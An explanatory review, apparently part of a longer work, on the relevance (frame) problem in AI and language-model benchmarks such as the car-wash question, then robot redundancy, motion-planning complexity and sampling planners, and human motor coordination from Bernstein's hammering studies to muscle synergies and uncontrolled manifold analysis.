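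Computer models of analogy illustrate how much time parallel search can save. ARCS, which looks for a stored case that resembles the present one, can take 100 times as long on a serial computer when its memory holds ten times as many cases. Another model, MAC/FAC, can compare the present case with every stored case simultaneously, so with enough parallel hardware the time doesn't grow with the size of the memory. But the amount of hardware does grow, since a million cases need a million matchers. A brain with 100 billion neurons might have that many matchers, but it couldn't have a separate specialist for each of the 10¹⁷ triples that a million facts form.

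Repeated broadcasting might avoid the need for so many specialists. A broadcast that the wagon is moving could activate a specialist that tracks what is on it, and that specialist's message about the bomb could then be broadcast and activate one that detects danger. This works only if the message about the bomb wins the competition against messages about the turning wheels. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. An elephant detector can base its rating on how closely something resembles an elephant, but they don't explain how specialists would produce good ratings in an unfamiliar situation. They also cite brain scans in which words that people saw consciously activated much more of the brain than words hidden from awareness. These scans are evidence that the brain broadcasts information, but they don't show that it selects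 the relevant information to broadcast.

### Relevance within and across contexts

Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. Within a context, a machine has to act flexibly on what matters to its current task. Across contexts, it has to adapt to new situations, even though nobody can list in advance all those that might arise. He proposes a different embodied mechanism for each problem.

His example for the first is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer a sound vibrates more strongly, so the female can turn towards that side. Two neurons between the ears and the motor system respond properly only to the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't produce the right movement. The cricket can find a mate without classifying sounds or looking up what matters, because its mechanism works only for the relevant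 sound.

Wheeler claims that special-purpose links like this one solve the problem within a context, but he admits that it remains mysterious how any collection of them could solve it across contexts. The song's relevance was fixed in advance, by evolution in the cricket and by Webb in the robot. Dreyfus similarly complained that Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

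To explain how a machine could find what is relevant across contexts, Wheeler looks to systems whose parts continually change one another's roles. GasNets, for example, are artificial neural networks in which a simulated gas spreads from some neurons and alters how others behave. Researchers have evolved GasNets that control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler thinks such systems may make open-ended adaptation possible, but calls the evidence "far from decisive". The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because a robot can home in on a target without ever meeting a new kind of situation. Gomila and Müller's hope for the perception-action loop is therefore supported by a working example within a context, but only by a conjecture across contexts.

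Dreyfus claimed more for embodiment: he thought that experience gradually changes how situations look to a skilled person, so that they prompt the right response without any inner description of the world. He suggested a possible mechanism from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on patterns of brain activity shaped by past experience, and applied it to both of Wheeler's problems. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, replies that Dreyfus rejected representations too hastily. Wheeler also keeps some of them, such as a robot's temporary map of the directions in which it would hit something.

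### What do language models show?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, but they don't store their knowledge as a list of sentences to search. For a given model and prompt length, producing the next word takes about the same computation however many facts the training text contained. A language model therefore avoids the exhaustive search that made R1D1 and R2D1 fail. It can still fail as R1 did, by not using information it has.

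It is easier to test whether a machine can keep track of what an action changes than whether it can find what is relevant. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a model works out the state that results from a series of actions, then checks a question against that state. The benchmarks it uses contain questions about whether an action is possible, or what is true after several actions, in small worlds such as a set of blocks. Their designers have already chosen the objects and actions, so these benchmarks test keeping track of changes much more than finding what is relevant.

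Language models can get even simple updates wrong if they act without reasoning first. In an experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the prompt said whether a file was locked and later announced a change. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted immediately, it tended to follow the outdated state. It moved the currently locked file in 17 pairs of test cases and the currently unlocked one in 4. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37.

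*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested relevance more directly. Thirteen models had to guide a visitor to a library, given ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car, a building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom. The prompt then closed a path and added a trip to a museum. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, while several small models scored 10 or less. Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed for the frame problem. This is weak evidence, because the test used only one scenario, with five attempts per model, and the grader was GPT-4o, one of the models tested. Listing the ten facts also made the task much easier, since a robot in a real city would have to notice them.

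A simpler question became popular in February 2026. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Heejin Jo calls this "a clean modern example" of the frame problem, because the question leaves out where the car is.

A model could also answer "drive" just because it is biased toward the cautious option. To check for this, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit removes the hidden requirement. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the problem of carrying something heavy. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the better choice. The table gives the results for four of the ten models, which answered each question seven times.

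| | Met the requirement when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions about as well as the raters did, and the other nine models did worse. The raters' scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. The requirement that models missed most often was that something be present, like the car at the car wash. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

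Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models. Six preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, but with a shift towards driving. The need for the car acted as one more factor to weigh against distance, when it should have decided the answer at any distance.

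Irrelevant details can make such mistakes more likely. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that were impossible for an everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the flaw and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and models did worse when there were more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues selected tasks that had already made a model fail, so these results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

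The models often failed even though they had the necessary knowledge. Wu and colleagues examined cases where four models had identified the flaw but gone along with the task anyway. When asked about the same facts without the distracting task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. A system can therefore detect a relevant fact and still fail to act on it, a possibility that Dennett's story leaves out.

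The evidence on whether better instructions help is mixed. In Jo's study, a structured prompt raised accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports 100% with the same method in a 10-line prompt but only 0–30% in a 60-line one. Wu and colleagues got large improvements by telling models to check first whether a task was feasible. But neither the car-wash question nor Wu's impossible tasks would show whether a model had just become more likely to see problems everywhere. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models with their paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably made a model better at telling the two versions apart, by about four percentage points.

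Philosophers had argued long before these experiments that neural networks would inherit the relevance problem. The results support this for the epistemological form of the problem, since most of the models confuse relevant and irrelevant requirements more often than people do. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is hard to reconcile with Fodor's view that computation cannot explain such judgements, at least for short everyday questions. The models Li and colleagues tested date from July 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The tested models learned to judge relevance from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas a robot learning by acting would have to learn from far fewer examples.

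## Why do extra joints make movement hard to compute?

A robot with more joints than its task requires can do the task in many postures, so its controller has to choose one. This is the problem of redundancy. If the robot needs a path around obstacles, each extra joint also adds a dimension to the space of postures it must search. Only the growth of this search is a combinatorial explosion, though people often confuse it with redundancy.

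### Choosing among many correct postures

A robot arm lying flat on a table might have three links, each one unit long. Its first joint is at the point (0, 0), and each joint angle is the turn from the previous link. With the angles at 0, 90 and 0 degrees, the first link points right and the other two point up, so the tip is at (1, 2). The arm could also get there by going up, right and up (90, −90 and 90 degrees), or up, up and right (90, 0 and −90 degrees). There are infinitely many postures in between, because the target fixes two coordinates and the arm has three angles.

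Choosing one combination from infinitely many doesn't necessarily take much computation. The equation x + y = 1 also has infinitely many solutions, but anyone who wants the two numbers to be equal can write down a half and a half without examining the rest. Kimura, Yokozawa and Ozaki (2021) explain in *Clarifying the Biomechanical Concept of Coordination* that researchers who regard the brain as a computer see a problem here because such a choice seems to need an enormous amount of computation.

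Robots often make the choice using the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into tip speeds. Each column shows how the tip moves when one joint turns anticlockwise at one radian per second and the others stay still. For the arm at 0, 90 and 0 degrees, the Jacobian is:

| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip speed to the right | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Tip speed upwards | 1 | 0 | 0 |

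Joint 2 is two units directly below the tip, so turning it moves the tip left at two units per second. Joint 3 is only one unit below the tip, so turning it moves the tip left half as fast. Joint 1 is below and to the left of the tip, so turning it moves the tip both left and up.

Suppose the tip should move left at one unit per second, a velocity of (−1, 0). Joint 1 must stay still, because it is the only joint that moves the tip up or down. Joint 2 could produce the motion alone at a speed of 0.5, joint 3 could produce it alone at a speed of 1, or both could turn together. The pseudoinverse, a matrix calculated from the Jacobian, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared joint speeds. Here the joint speeds are (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the sum of their squares is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for joint 2 alone and 1 for joint 3 alone.

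When the rows of the Jacobian J are independent, its pseudoinverse is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix to invert, JJᵀ, has one row for each number that the task fixes, so it has two rows for the flat arm and six for the position and orientation of a hand in space, however many joints there are. An extra joint adds only one column to J, so the work of computing the pseudoinverse grows in proportion to the number of joints.

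### Using the spare motion

The null space of the Jacobian contains the joint motions that leave the tip still. For the flat arm, one of them is (0, 1, −2), in which joint 2 moves the tip left at two units per second while joint 3 moves it right at the same speed. A controller can add any multiple of this motion to its solution without changing the tip's motion. For example, if joint 2 is close to its limit, the controller can subtract 0.4 times the null-space motion from (0, 0.4, 0.2) to get (0, 0, 1), which moves only joint 3.

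Robots use the spare motion from extra joints for secondary goals, such as keeping an elbow away from a wall. Some researchers who study human movement call the body's extra freedom "abundance" because it helps people cope with disturbances. Extra joints also don't necessarily reduce the proportion of postures that are suitable. A new joint with ten settings gives ten times as many postures, but also roughly ten times as many that reach a target well within range.

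The pseudoinverse applies only to the arm's current posture, so the controller must recalculate it as the arm moves. A series of small joint motions also may not add up to the shortest movement overall. When the arm is almost straight and the tip has to move further out, the pseudoinverse produces very high joint speeds. A common remedy is damping, which makes the joint motions smaller but causes a small error at the tip.

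*cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) used damped steps to find postures for a simulated humanoid with 48 degrees of freedom. In batches of 100 problems, the program succeeded every time, in 34 milliseconds. When it also had to keep the robot's parts from hitting one another, it succeeded 99.6% of the time and took 533 milliseconds. The humanoid has about 162,000 pairs of parts to check for collisions, compared with 818 for a seven-joint arm, which is a large increase but far from an exponential one.

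### Finding a way around obstacles

A controller that moves the hand straight towards a cup may drive the elbow into a shelf. To reach the cup, the arm may first have to back away from it. Motion planners search for such detours in configuration space, where each posture is a point and each joint adds a dimension. Obstacles take up regions of this space, and the planner must find a continuous path through the rest, called the free space.

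The simplest approach is to put a grid over the space. If every joint can turn a full circle and the grid has a setting every ten degrees, each joint has 36 settings.

| Joints | Postures on the grid | Time to check a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46,656 | 47 microseconds |
| 7 | 78 billion | 78 seconds |
| 14 | 6 × 10²¹ | 195,000 years |
| 29 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10²⁸ years |

Even this grid is too coarse for many tasks. When an outstretched one-metre arm turns ten degrees at the shoulder, the hand moves 17 centimetres, enough to miss a gap in a shelf. Halving the spacing makes the grid 128 times as large for seven joints and 16,384 times as large for fourteen.

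Mathematicians also devised exact methods, which describe the free space with equations and always find a path if there is one. *Complexity of Planning* (Solovey, 2020) gives their running times for a robot with d degrees of freedom and surroundings described by n geometric features. Jacob Schwartz and Micha Sharir's method takes time proportional to n raised to the power 3ᵈ⁻¹. John Canny later reduced the power to d⁴, or d² if the method makes some random choices. With ten features and seven joints, even the smallest of these powers, d², gives 10⁴⁹ steps.

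### How hard is motion planning in general?

In 1979 John Reif proved that motion planning is PSPACE-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. LaValle (2020) explains in *Lower bounds for motion planning* that the proof uses a robot with many dangling parts that must move through a complicated system of tunnels. Together, the robot and the tunnels simulate a computer, much as Bylander's STRIPS actions do.

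Canny later showed that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning, so a fast general method for either would give a fast method for the other. Gomila and Müller were therefore right to compare the explosions in logic and movement, although the comparison holds for searching for a plan and not for writing frame axioms.

Like Bylander's, these are worst-case results, and the robot in Reif's proof is not one a factory would need. The proof also depends on letting the number of joints grow without limit. LaValle notes that if the number of dimensions is capped, even at 2¹⁰⁰⁰, motion planning formally counts as solvable in polynomial time, a conclusion with "no practical value".

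Finding the *shortest* path can be hard even with only three degrees of freedom. Canny proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-hard for an object that slides through three-dimensional space without turning. In this case, the difficulty comes from the number of obstacles.

### Random sampling

In the 1990s roboticists stopped trying to map the whole free space. A computer can quickly check whether a single posture collides with anything, so a planner can test random postures and connect the good ones. The probabilistic roadmap method, or PRM, works like this:

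1. Pick a random posture and keep it if it doesn't collide with anything.
2. Try to connect it to nearby postures already kept, by moving all the joints steadily from one to the other and checking for collisions along the way.
3. After enough samples, connect the start and goal to this network and search it for a route.

In *Probabilistic Roadmaps for Robot Path Planning*, Kavraki and Latombe report success with robots that have 3 to 16 degrees of freedom, in known, unchanging surroundings. The robot can reuse the network for other movements in the same place.

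A rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, suits a single movement better. It starts from the robot's current posture. At each step, the planner picks a random posture, finds the nearest one in the tree and extends the tree a short way towards the random one. More of the random postures fall in large unexplored regions, so the tree tends to spread into them. A popular version, RRT-Connect, grows a second tree from the goal and tries to join the two.

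Hsu, Latombe and Kurniawati, in *On the Probabilistic Foundations of Probabilistic Roadmap Planning*, use what they call visibility to explain why a small network can succeed where a grid needs billions of points. Two postures are visible to each other if the robot can move straight from one to the other without a collision. If a tenth of the free space is visible from the goal, the chance that 100 random free postures all fall outside that tenth is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

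The number of joints doesn't appear in this calculation, but it might still matter because extra joints could shrink the visible share. Hsu and colleagues infer from the success of PRM that this share often stays large in practice. So the method works partly because ordinary rooms and shelves are easier than the worst case.

PRM and RRT give a weaker guarantee. They are probabilistically complete, which means if a path exists, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as the planner keeps running. Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023) note in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* that such planners often can't deal with problems that have no solution. A failed search may mean that the goal is unreachable or just that the planner needs more samples. The first path found may also be needlessly long. Versions of both methods published in 2010, PRM* and RRT*, get closer to the shortest path as they add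 samples.

### Narrow passages

Hsu and colleagues also tested two large rooms joined by a thin corridor. Nearly half the free space is visible from most points, so a few samples cover both rooms, but connecting the rooms requires samples in or near the corridor. PRM's running time rose sharply as the corridor narrowed.

Extra joints can make a passage much harder to find. If a robot has to keep each of five joints within a window covering 1% of its range to get through a gap, only one random posture in ten billion will fit. Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019) studied a similar case in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, with five-dimensional mazes whose passages are 0.01 wide in a space one unit across. They proved that a probabilistic roadmap needs at least 9.2 billion samples to guarantee a path through every such maze, however the samples are placed.

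Wider passages reduce the number of samples needed to guarantee success, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the path stays at least 0.1 units from every obstacle, about 20,000 well-placed samples are enough in four dimensions, 350,000 in five and 6.4 million in six. Random sampling can therefore still run into the explosion, but it usually avoids it because most tasks don't require a planner that works for every possible arrangement of obstacles.

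Planners can find narrow passages more easily by sampling more where passages are likely. One method picks two postures close together and keeps one only if the other collides, which concentrates the samples near obstacles. This method was 92 times as fast as uniform sampling in Hsu and colleagues' corridor, and 40 times as fast for a robot arm reaching under a car on a lift. In *Narrow Passage Sampling for Probabilistic Roadmap Planning*, Sun, Hsu and colleagues describe the bridge test, which looks for two colliding postures with a free one halfway between them, a sign of a gap.

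The shape of the free space can matter more than the number of joints. Orthey and colleagues tested RRT-Connect on six reaching tasks for robots with 6 to 31 degrees of freedom, and it succeeded every time on five of them. They also tested planners on six narrow-passage problems with only 2 to 10 degrees of freedom, including one where an object made of two L-shapes had to pass through a square hole. Even the best planners came close to a 100% success rate on only three of these problems.

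### Improving a whole path at once

Trajectory optimisation starts with a rough path and improves it through many small adjustments. Sundaralingam and colleagues describe each joint's movement as a smooth curve, shaped by numbers called control points. With 20 control points per joint, for example, a seven-joint arm has 140 numbers to adjust and a fourteen-joint robot has 280, so the count grows in proportion to the number of joints rather than exponentially.

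The program makes the path shorter and smoother and reduces the energy it uses. The arm also has to avoid obstacles and itself, stay within the limits of its joints and motors, reach the target and stop. The motor limits matter because a path that avoids every obstacle may still be impossible with a heavy load. In tests on 2,600 problems with a seven-joint arm carrying three kilograms, planners that left out the forces involved produced usable movements only 72–77% of the time. Sundaralingam and colleagues' program succeeded 99.7% of the time. It took about 42 milliseconds per plan, compared with 35 when it left out the forces.

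This approach can get stuck because it relies on small adjustments. If a path runs straight through a pillar, the program may push one part to the left and another to the right, leaving the path caught on the pillar even though a completely different route would be clear. *PrismPlan* (Wu, Liu and Wang, 2026) found this problem in CHOMP, an optimiser that always starts from a straight line. CHOMP solved 80 of 800 problems for a seven-joint arm in one second, and the same 80 in two seconds. The cuRobo programs reduce the risk by starting from many different paths at once, including some from a roadmap planner.

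### How well do planners cope with more joints?

Wu, Liu and Wang compared six planners that all used the same collision checker on the same graphics card and had two seconds for each problem. The table shows how many of the feasible problems each one solved.

| Planner | Arm, 7 joints | Arm and lifting torso, 8 joints | Two arms, 14 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random trees (pRRTC) | 100% | 100% | 90.1% |
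| Random graph refined for short paths (MIT*) | 78.5% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Parallel grid search (wPA*SE) | 96.3% | 50.4% | 11.0% |
| Grid search with several heuristics (MHA*) | 92.0% | 46.3% | 32.0% |
| Optimiser with random variations (STOMP) | 78.6% | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| Optimiser from a straight line (CHOMP) | 10.2% | 0% | 0% |

The two random trees had median times of 11, 21 and 50 milliseconds on the problems they solved. Grid search was faster for the seven-joint arm, at about 3 milliseconds, because its heuristics let it skip most of the grid. But it failed on most of the two-armed problems. Random sampling alone doesn't explain the difference, since MIT* also samples at random and solved none of the two-armed problems.

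Wu, Liu and Wang conclude that differences in the planners' performance depend more on the number of dimensions than on clutter. The table only partly supports this. The success rate of both grid searches nearly halved between seven joints and eight, but the eight-joint robot also had a different body and was tested in different scenes. STOMP did better with fourteen joints than with eight.

Other results suggest that fourteen joints aren't the main reason for the random trees' failures either. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) reports that RRT-Connect solved all of the same two-armed problems, in a median of 2.3 milliseconds. PrismPlan puts a box around every obstacle, which makes gaps narrower and may account for some of its failures.

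Thomason and colleagues achieved this speed on a single core of an ordinary processor by checking several postures at once. Their method took a median of 40 microseconds for a seven-joint arm, making it about 400 times as fast as the standard software they compared it with. On the ten-degree grid, a 400-fold speed-up would offset the added computation from fewer than two extra joints. Faster computing has made planning more useful, but fourteen joints became manageable because planners avoided the grid.

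### Contacts bring back a discrete choice

Walking, climbing and handling objects all require a robot to touch things. Each possible contact is either on or off, so k possible contacts give 2ᵏ combinations, called contact modes. A humanoid that can support itself on its hands, elbows, knees and feet has eight possible contacts and 256 modes. A movement with ten stages has 256¹⁰ possible sequences of modes, or about 10²⁴.

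Some of these modes are physically impossible, and contacts usually change a few at a time. If at most one contact changes at each stage, the robot has nine options per stage, and the total falls to about 3.5 billion sequences, but it still grows ninefold with each added stage. Choosing a sequence of contacts is much like choosing a sequence of actions in symbolic AI, except that the planner must also find joint movements and forces that make each sequence work.

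Contact with surfaces complicates both sampling and optimisation. Orthey and colleagues explain that a random posture has zero chance of placing a hand exactly on a surface, because the postures that do so take up no volume in configuration space. A planner can treat a thin layer around the surface as contact, or move each sample onto the surface, but it must still choose which surfaces to use.

Optimisers run into a different problem, because small adjustments don't reveal when a new contact would help. If a robot's hand is one centimetre above a table, the table gives it no support, and lowering the hand by a millimetre doesn't change that. Engineers can avoid having to choose contacts during optimisation by fixing their order in advance, such as left foot, right foot, left foot. This works on a flat floor but not for a robot that has to clamber over rubble.

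A planner that has learned from examples can propose a movement without comparing every sequence of contacts. *DiPLO* (2026) describes one for a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that picks up, carries and puts down objects. Its neural network predicts, up to about 12 times a second, how the robot and the object will move over the next 1.28 seconds, and a separate controller moves the joints to follow that prediction. The real robot succeeded in all 15 attempts, which is promising, but a robot that failed 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 15 times in a row.

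### What engineers had solved before 2012

When Gomila and Müller proposed active exploration in 2012, roboticists already had the pseudoinverse for handling redundancy and random sampling for planning arm movements in known surroundings with ample free space. Neither method requires a robot to explore its environment. An RRT, which is a random-sampling method, explores only a computer model. Thomason and colleagues' program can plan a whole movement in such a model in less time than a real arm needs to start moving.

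The value of exploration therefore depends on whether it helps with harder cases, especially long sequences of contacts, and with obtaining the model. All the calculations with the Jacobian assume that somebody has measured the robot's links, and the planners also need the positions of obstacles. In the *DiPLO* experiments, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the object. A robot without such information might have to learn by trial how its joints move its hand, which would be much slower because each trial moves a real body.

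## How do people coordinate more joints and muscles than a task needs?

Children learn to control bodies far more complicated than a factory robot without being given the measurements of their own arms. *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks* (Park, 2026) gives the human body about 600 muscles and 100 mechanical degrees of freedom, while *10 DoF synergies and UCM*, a set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, gives about 750 muscles and 50 degrees of freedom. The arm alone has seven degrees of freedom from shoulder to wrist, and Lancaster University's *Degrees of freedom (or Bernstein's) problem* counts 26 muscles that move them.

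Bernstein's problem is how the nervous system coordinates more joints and muscles than a task needs. Having many options doesn't by itself make a choice hard, as the pseudoinverse shows for robot arms. Martin, Reimann and Schöner (2019) point out in *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* that a network of neurons could produce the same solution every time. The brain would then have no problem to solve, and only scientists would have to work out which solution it used. But people perform the same task in different ways under different conditions, and a theory of coordination has to explain how.

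### Bernstein's hammer

In the 1920s and 1930s, Bernstein photographed people hammering, walking and playing the piano, and calculated the motion of each joint from the pictures. Latash (2021) recounts his most famous observation in *Understanding and Synergy*. When professional blacksmiths swung a hammer, the path of its tip varied less from stroke to stroke than the paths of their individual joints. If the joints' errors had been independent, they would have added up at the hammer, so the joints seemed to be compensating for one another.

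Martin and colleagues identify two problems with Bernstein's original report. He lined up the strokes by their ends rather than their beginnings, which could make the hammer look steadier than it was, because every good stroke ends in about the same place. He also compared variation in the hammer's position directly with variation in the body's posture, although one is a distance and the other a set of angles. If an arm and hammer together measure one metre, turning the shoulder one degree moves the tip 1.7 centimetres, and there is no obvious way to say which number is larger. Martin and colleagues still accept Bernstein's basic idea, because later experiments found the same kind of compensation when they measured both in joint angles.

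Bernstein also studied hammering for more practical reasons. *Forward to Bernstein* (Biryukova and Sirotkina, 2020) describes a 1923 paper in which he compared a stroke that swings the upper arm out to the side with one that keeps the whole arm in a vertical plane. The sideways swing was more efficient, partly because it used the strongest shoulder muscle better.

According to Latash, Bernstein argued that the brain could not prescribe every force and path in advance, because nerve signals take time and outside forces change unpredictably. The chapter on the "basic problem of coordination" in Bernstein's *On the Construction of Movement* (1946) also covers muscle elasticity and the "principle of sensory correction". The book describes a patient with brain damage who couldn't raise a hand when told to, but could easily do so when asked to take off a hat. The arm could still make the movement,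 so the damage must have affected how the nervous system organised the movement for a particular task.

Latash notes that Bernstein wrote of eliminating the extra degrees of freedom in some passages and described their benefits in others. Researchers have since developed both ideas.

### Controlling muscles in groups

One way to simplify control is to command several muscles or joints as a group. Researchers call such a group a synergy, although they also use the word for parts that compensate for each other's errors. Bernstein found such grouping in people eating with a spoon. According to Biryukova and Sirotkina, the arm's seven degrees of freedom moved in three independent groups, one of which combined the elbow with all three rotations of the shoulder.

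To look for groups of muscles, researchers record electrical activity from many muscles at once and use a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. *Speed-driven transitions between discrete and rhythmic dynamics in walking* gives the equation as:

M = WH + E

M is a table of recorded activity, with a row for each muscle and a column for each moment. W lists how strongly each synergy activates each muscle, H lists how active each synergy is at each moment, and E is the activity left unexplained. No entry in W or H can be negative, because a muscle can't be less than inactive. Here is an invented example with three muscles and two synergies:

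| | Weight in synergy 1 | Weight in synergy 2 | Activity when synergy 1 is at 2 and synergy 2 is at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Muscle B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Muscle C | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A computer starts with random numbers in W and H and repeatedly adjusts them to make E smaller. The result can depend on the starting numbers, so the walking study ran the method 100 times for each number of synergies from one to ten and looked for the run with the smallest error.

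More synergies always allow a closer fit, so researchers usually choose the smallest number that reproduces a set share of the variation in muscle activity. This threshold is a matter of judgement, and *The role of muscle synergies and task constraints*, a study of stroke patients, used 90%, while others use 80%. Park reports that four to eight synergies typically account for most of this variation across a wide range of tasks.

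If the brain controls muscles this way, it has far fewer combinations to choose from. Sixteen muscles with ten levels each allow 10¹⁶ combinations, but four synergies with ten levels each allow only 10,000. But synergies also reduce flexibility. In the example above, muscle B can't relax while A and C are active. *Neuromuscular control*, a review of the field, notes that such constraints would reduce the forces a limb can produce and make it harder to learn new tasks.

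### Do the groups come from the brain or the limb?

Finding a few patterns in muscle activity doesn't prove that the nervous system controls muscles in groups. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012) showed this with index fingers from cadavers in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*. They attached each finger's seven tendons to motors that kept them taut, moved the finger by hand, and measured how much each tendon lengthened or shortened. They then calculated the electrical activity each muscle would produce if it independently resisted being stretched. Two patterns accounted for more than 80% of the variation in this simulated activity.

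A limb has fewer joints than muscles, so its muscles can't all change length independently. When a finger bends, for example, the changes in its joint angles determine how much each of its seven tendons stretches. Muscles that respond only to their own stretch therefore appear to act in groups.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas found a similar effect when the fingertip pushed against a sensor. They tested all 128 combinations of tight and slack tendons, and used the results to calculate every muscle pattern that could produce a given force in each of 16 directions. Again, as few as two patterns explained over 80% of the variation. Two patterns for seven muscles is roughly the same ratio as in some earlier studies of living subjects, such as five patterns for 19 muscles in human reaching.

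Mechanics may not explain every result, though. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas needed seven patterns for 14 muscles in their simplified model of a leg pushing in different directions. If a real leg used only two or three patterns for the same task, mechanics alone would be a poor explanation.

More direct evidence that the nervous system groups muscles comes from an experiment cited in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*. People used their muscle activity to control a force in a virtual environment, and the researchers changed the effect of each muscle. People adapted more slowly when the new arrangement didn't fit their existing synergies. This is hard to explain if synergies are only a by-product of the limb's mechanics, because the computer determined the effect of each muscle.

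He, Salmas and colleagues (2025), in *State‐dependent neural representations of muscle synergies in the spinal cord*, looked for synergies inside the nervous system. They used light to activate neurons in the spinal cords of nine anaesthetised mice while recording from 13 spinal neurons and six leg muscles. For each neuron, they measured which muscles became more active around the time it fired, and this pattern matched one of the synergies found in the muscles. But when they changed the stimulation, the same neuron could match a different synergy, even though the overall set of synergies stayed the same. So the nervous system seems to group muscles without permanently assigning each neuron to one group. With so few neurons, all in anaesthetised animals, the experiment can't show how much this grouping simplifies ordinary movement.

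### Freezing and freeing joints

Beginners may simplify a movement more crudely, by first "freezing" some degrees of freedom, as Bernstein proposed (Gray, 2020, *Changes in Movement Coordination Associated With Skill Acquisition in Baseball Batting*). A new batter might hold the wrist rigid, or bend the wrist and elbow together as if they were one joint. With practice, the batter frees these joints and learns to make one compensate for another. If the elbow turns too slowly, for instance, the wrist can turn faster so that the bat still meets the ball.

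Gray cites a systematic review in which 10 of 13 studies supported early freezing. For example, people learning to throw darts or use a ski simulator moved some joints through a wider range after practice. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In one study of people learning to chip a soccer ball over a barrier, the hip's range of motion shrank until the fifth day and then grew, while the knee's and ankle's grew first and then levelled off or shrank. In a balance task, the ankle and hip moved more closely together after practice, the opposite of what Bernstein's proposal predicts.

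Freezing may also depend on how people learn. In a throwing experiment that Gray describes, one group started with a large target that gradually shrank, while another always aimed at the smallest target. The second group varied their arm movements less, and both groups varied their movements less under pressure than while counting tones. Some freezing may therefore come from consciously trying to control the movement.

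Freezing joints doesn't necessarily make movement easier for the brain to control, either. Beginners often stiffen a joint by tensing the muscles on both sides of it. Latash points out that this leaves fewer moving joints to coordinate but more active muscles.

Gray's own study analysed how 80 high-school baseball players timed their swings. A previous experiment had randomly divided them into four groups of 20. One group trained in a virtual batting cage that adjusted the speed, type and location of the pitches to each player's performance. Another had ordinary batting practice in the same virtual cage, a third had extra practice with real balls, and the control group had no extra training. The three training groups had two 45-minute sessions a week for six weeks. Force plates under the players' feet recorded when they stepped and shifted their weight.

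In the group with adaptive training, the time when the front foot landed became more variable (its standard deviation rose from 51 to 57 milliseconds), but the time when the bat reached the hitting zone became much less variable (from 32 to 15 milliseconds). The players were compensating for early differences later in the swing. Gray doubts that they had ever frozen their movements in Bernstein's sense, because all of them had played for more than eight years and already timed their swings differently for fast and slow pitches. The study is therefore better evidence that training improves compensation than that beginners freeze their joints.

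### Harmless and harmful variation

Uncontrolled manifold analysis measures this kind of compensation by dividing variation into a part that changes the result and a part that doesn't. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all combinations that give the same result, so for a hand position it follows the null space of the arm's Jacobian.

Suppose a person is trying to produce a total force of 10 newtons by pressing with two fingers. They usually press with 5 newtons from each finger, but on one attempt they press with 6.5 and 4.5. This difference has two parts. In the harmless part, one finger presses 1 newton harder and the other 1 newton more softly, which doesn't affect the total. In the harmful part, both fingers press 0.5 newtons harder, which raises the total to 11. The squares of the changes add up to 2 for the harmless part and 0.5 for the harmful part. A researcher averages these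 sums over many attempts. If the harmless average is larger, after allowing for the number of ways each kind of variation can occur, the fingers are compensating for each other.

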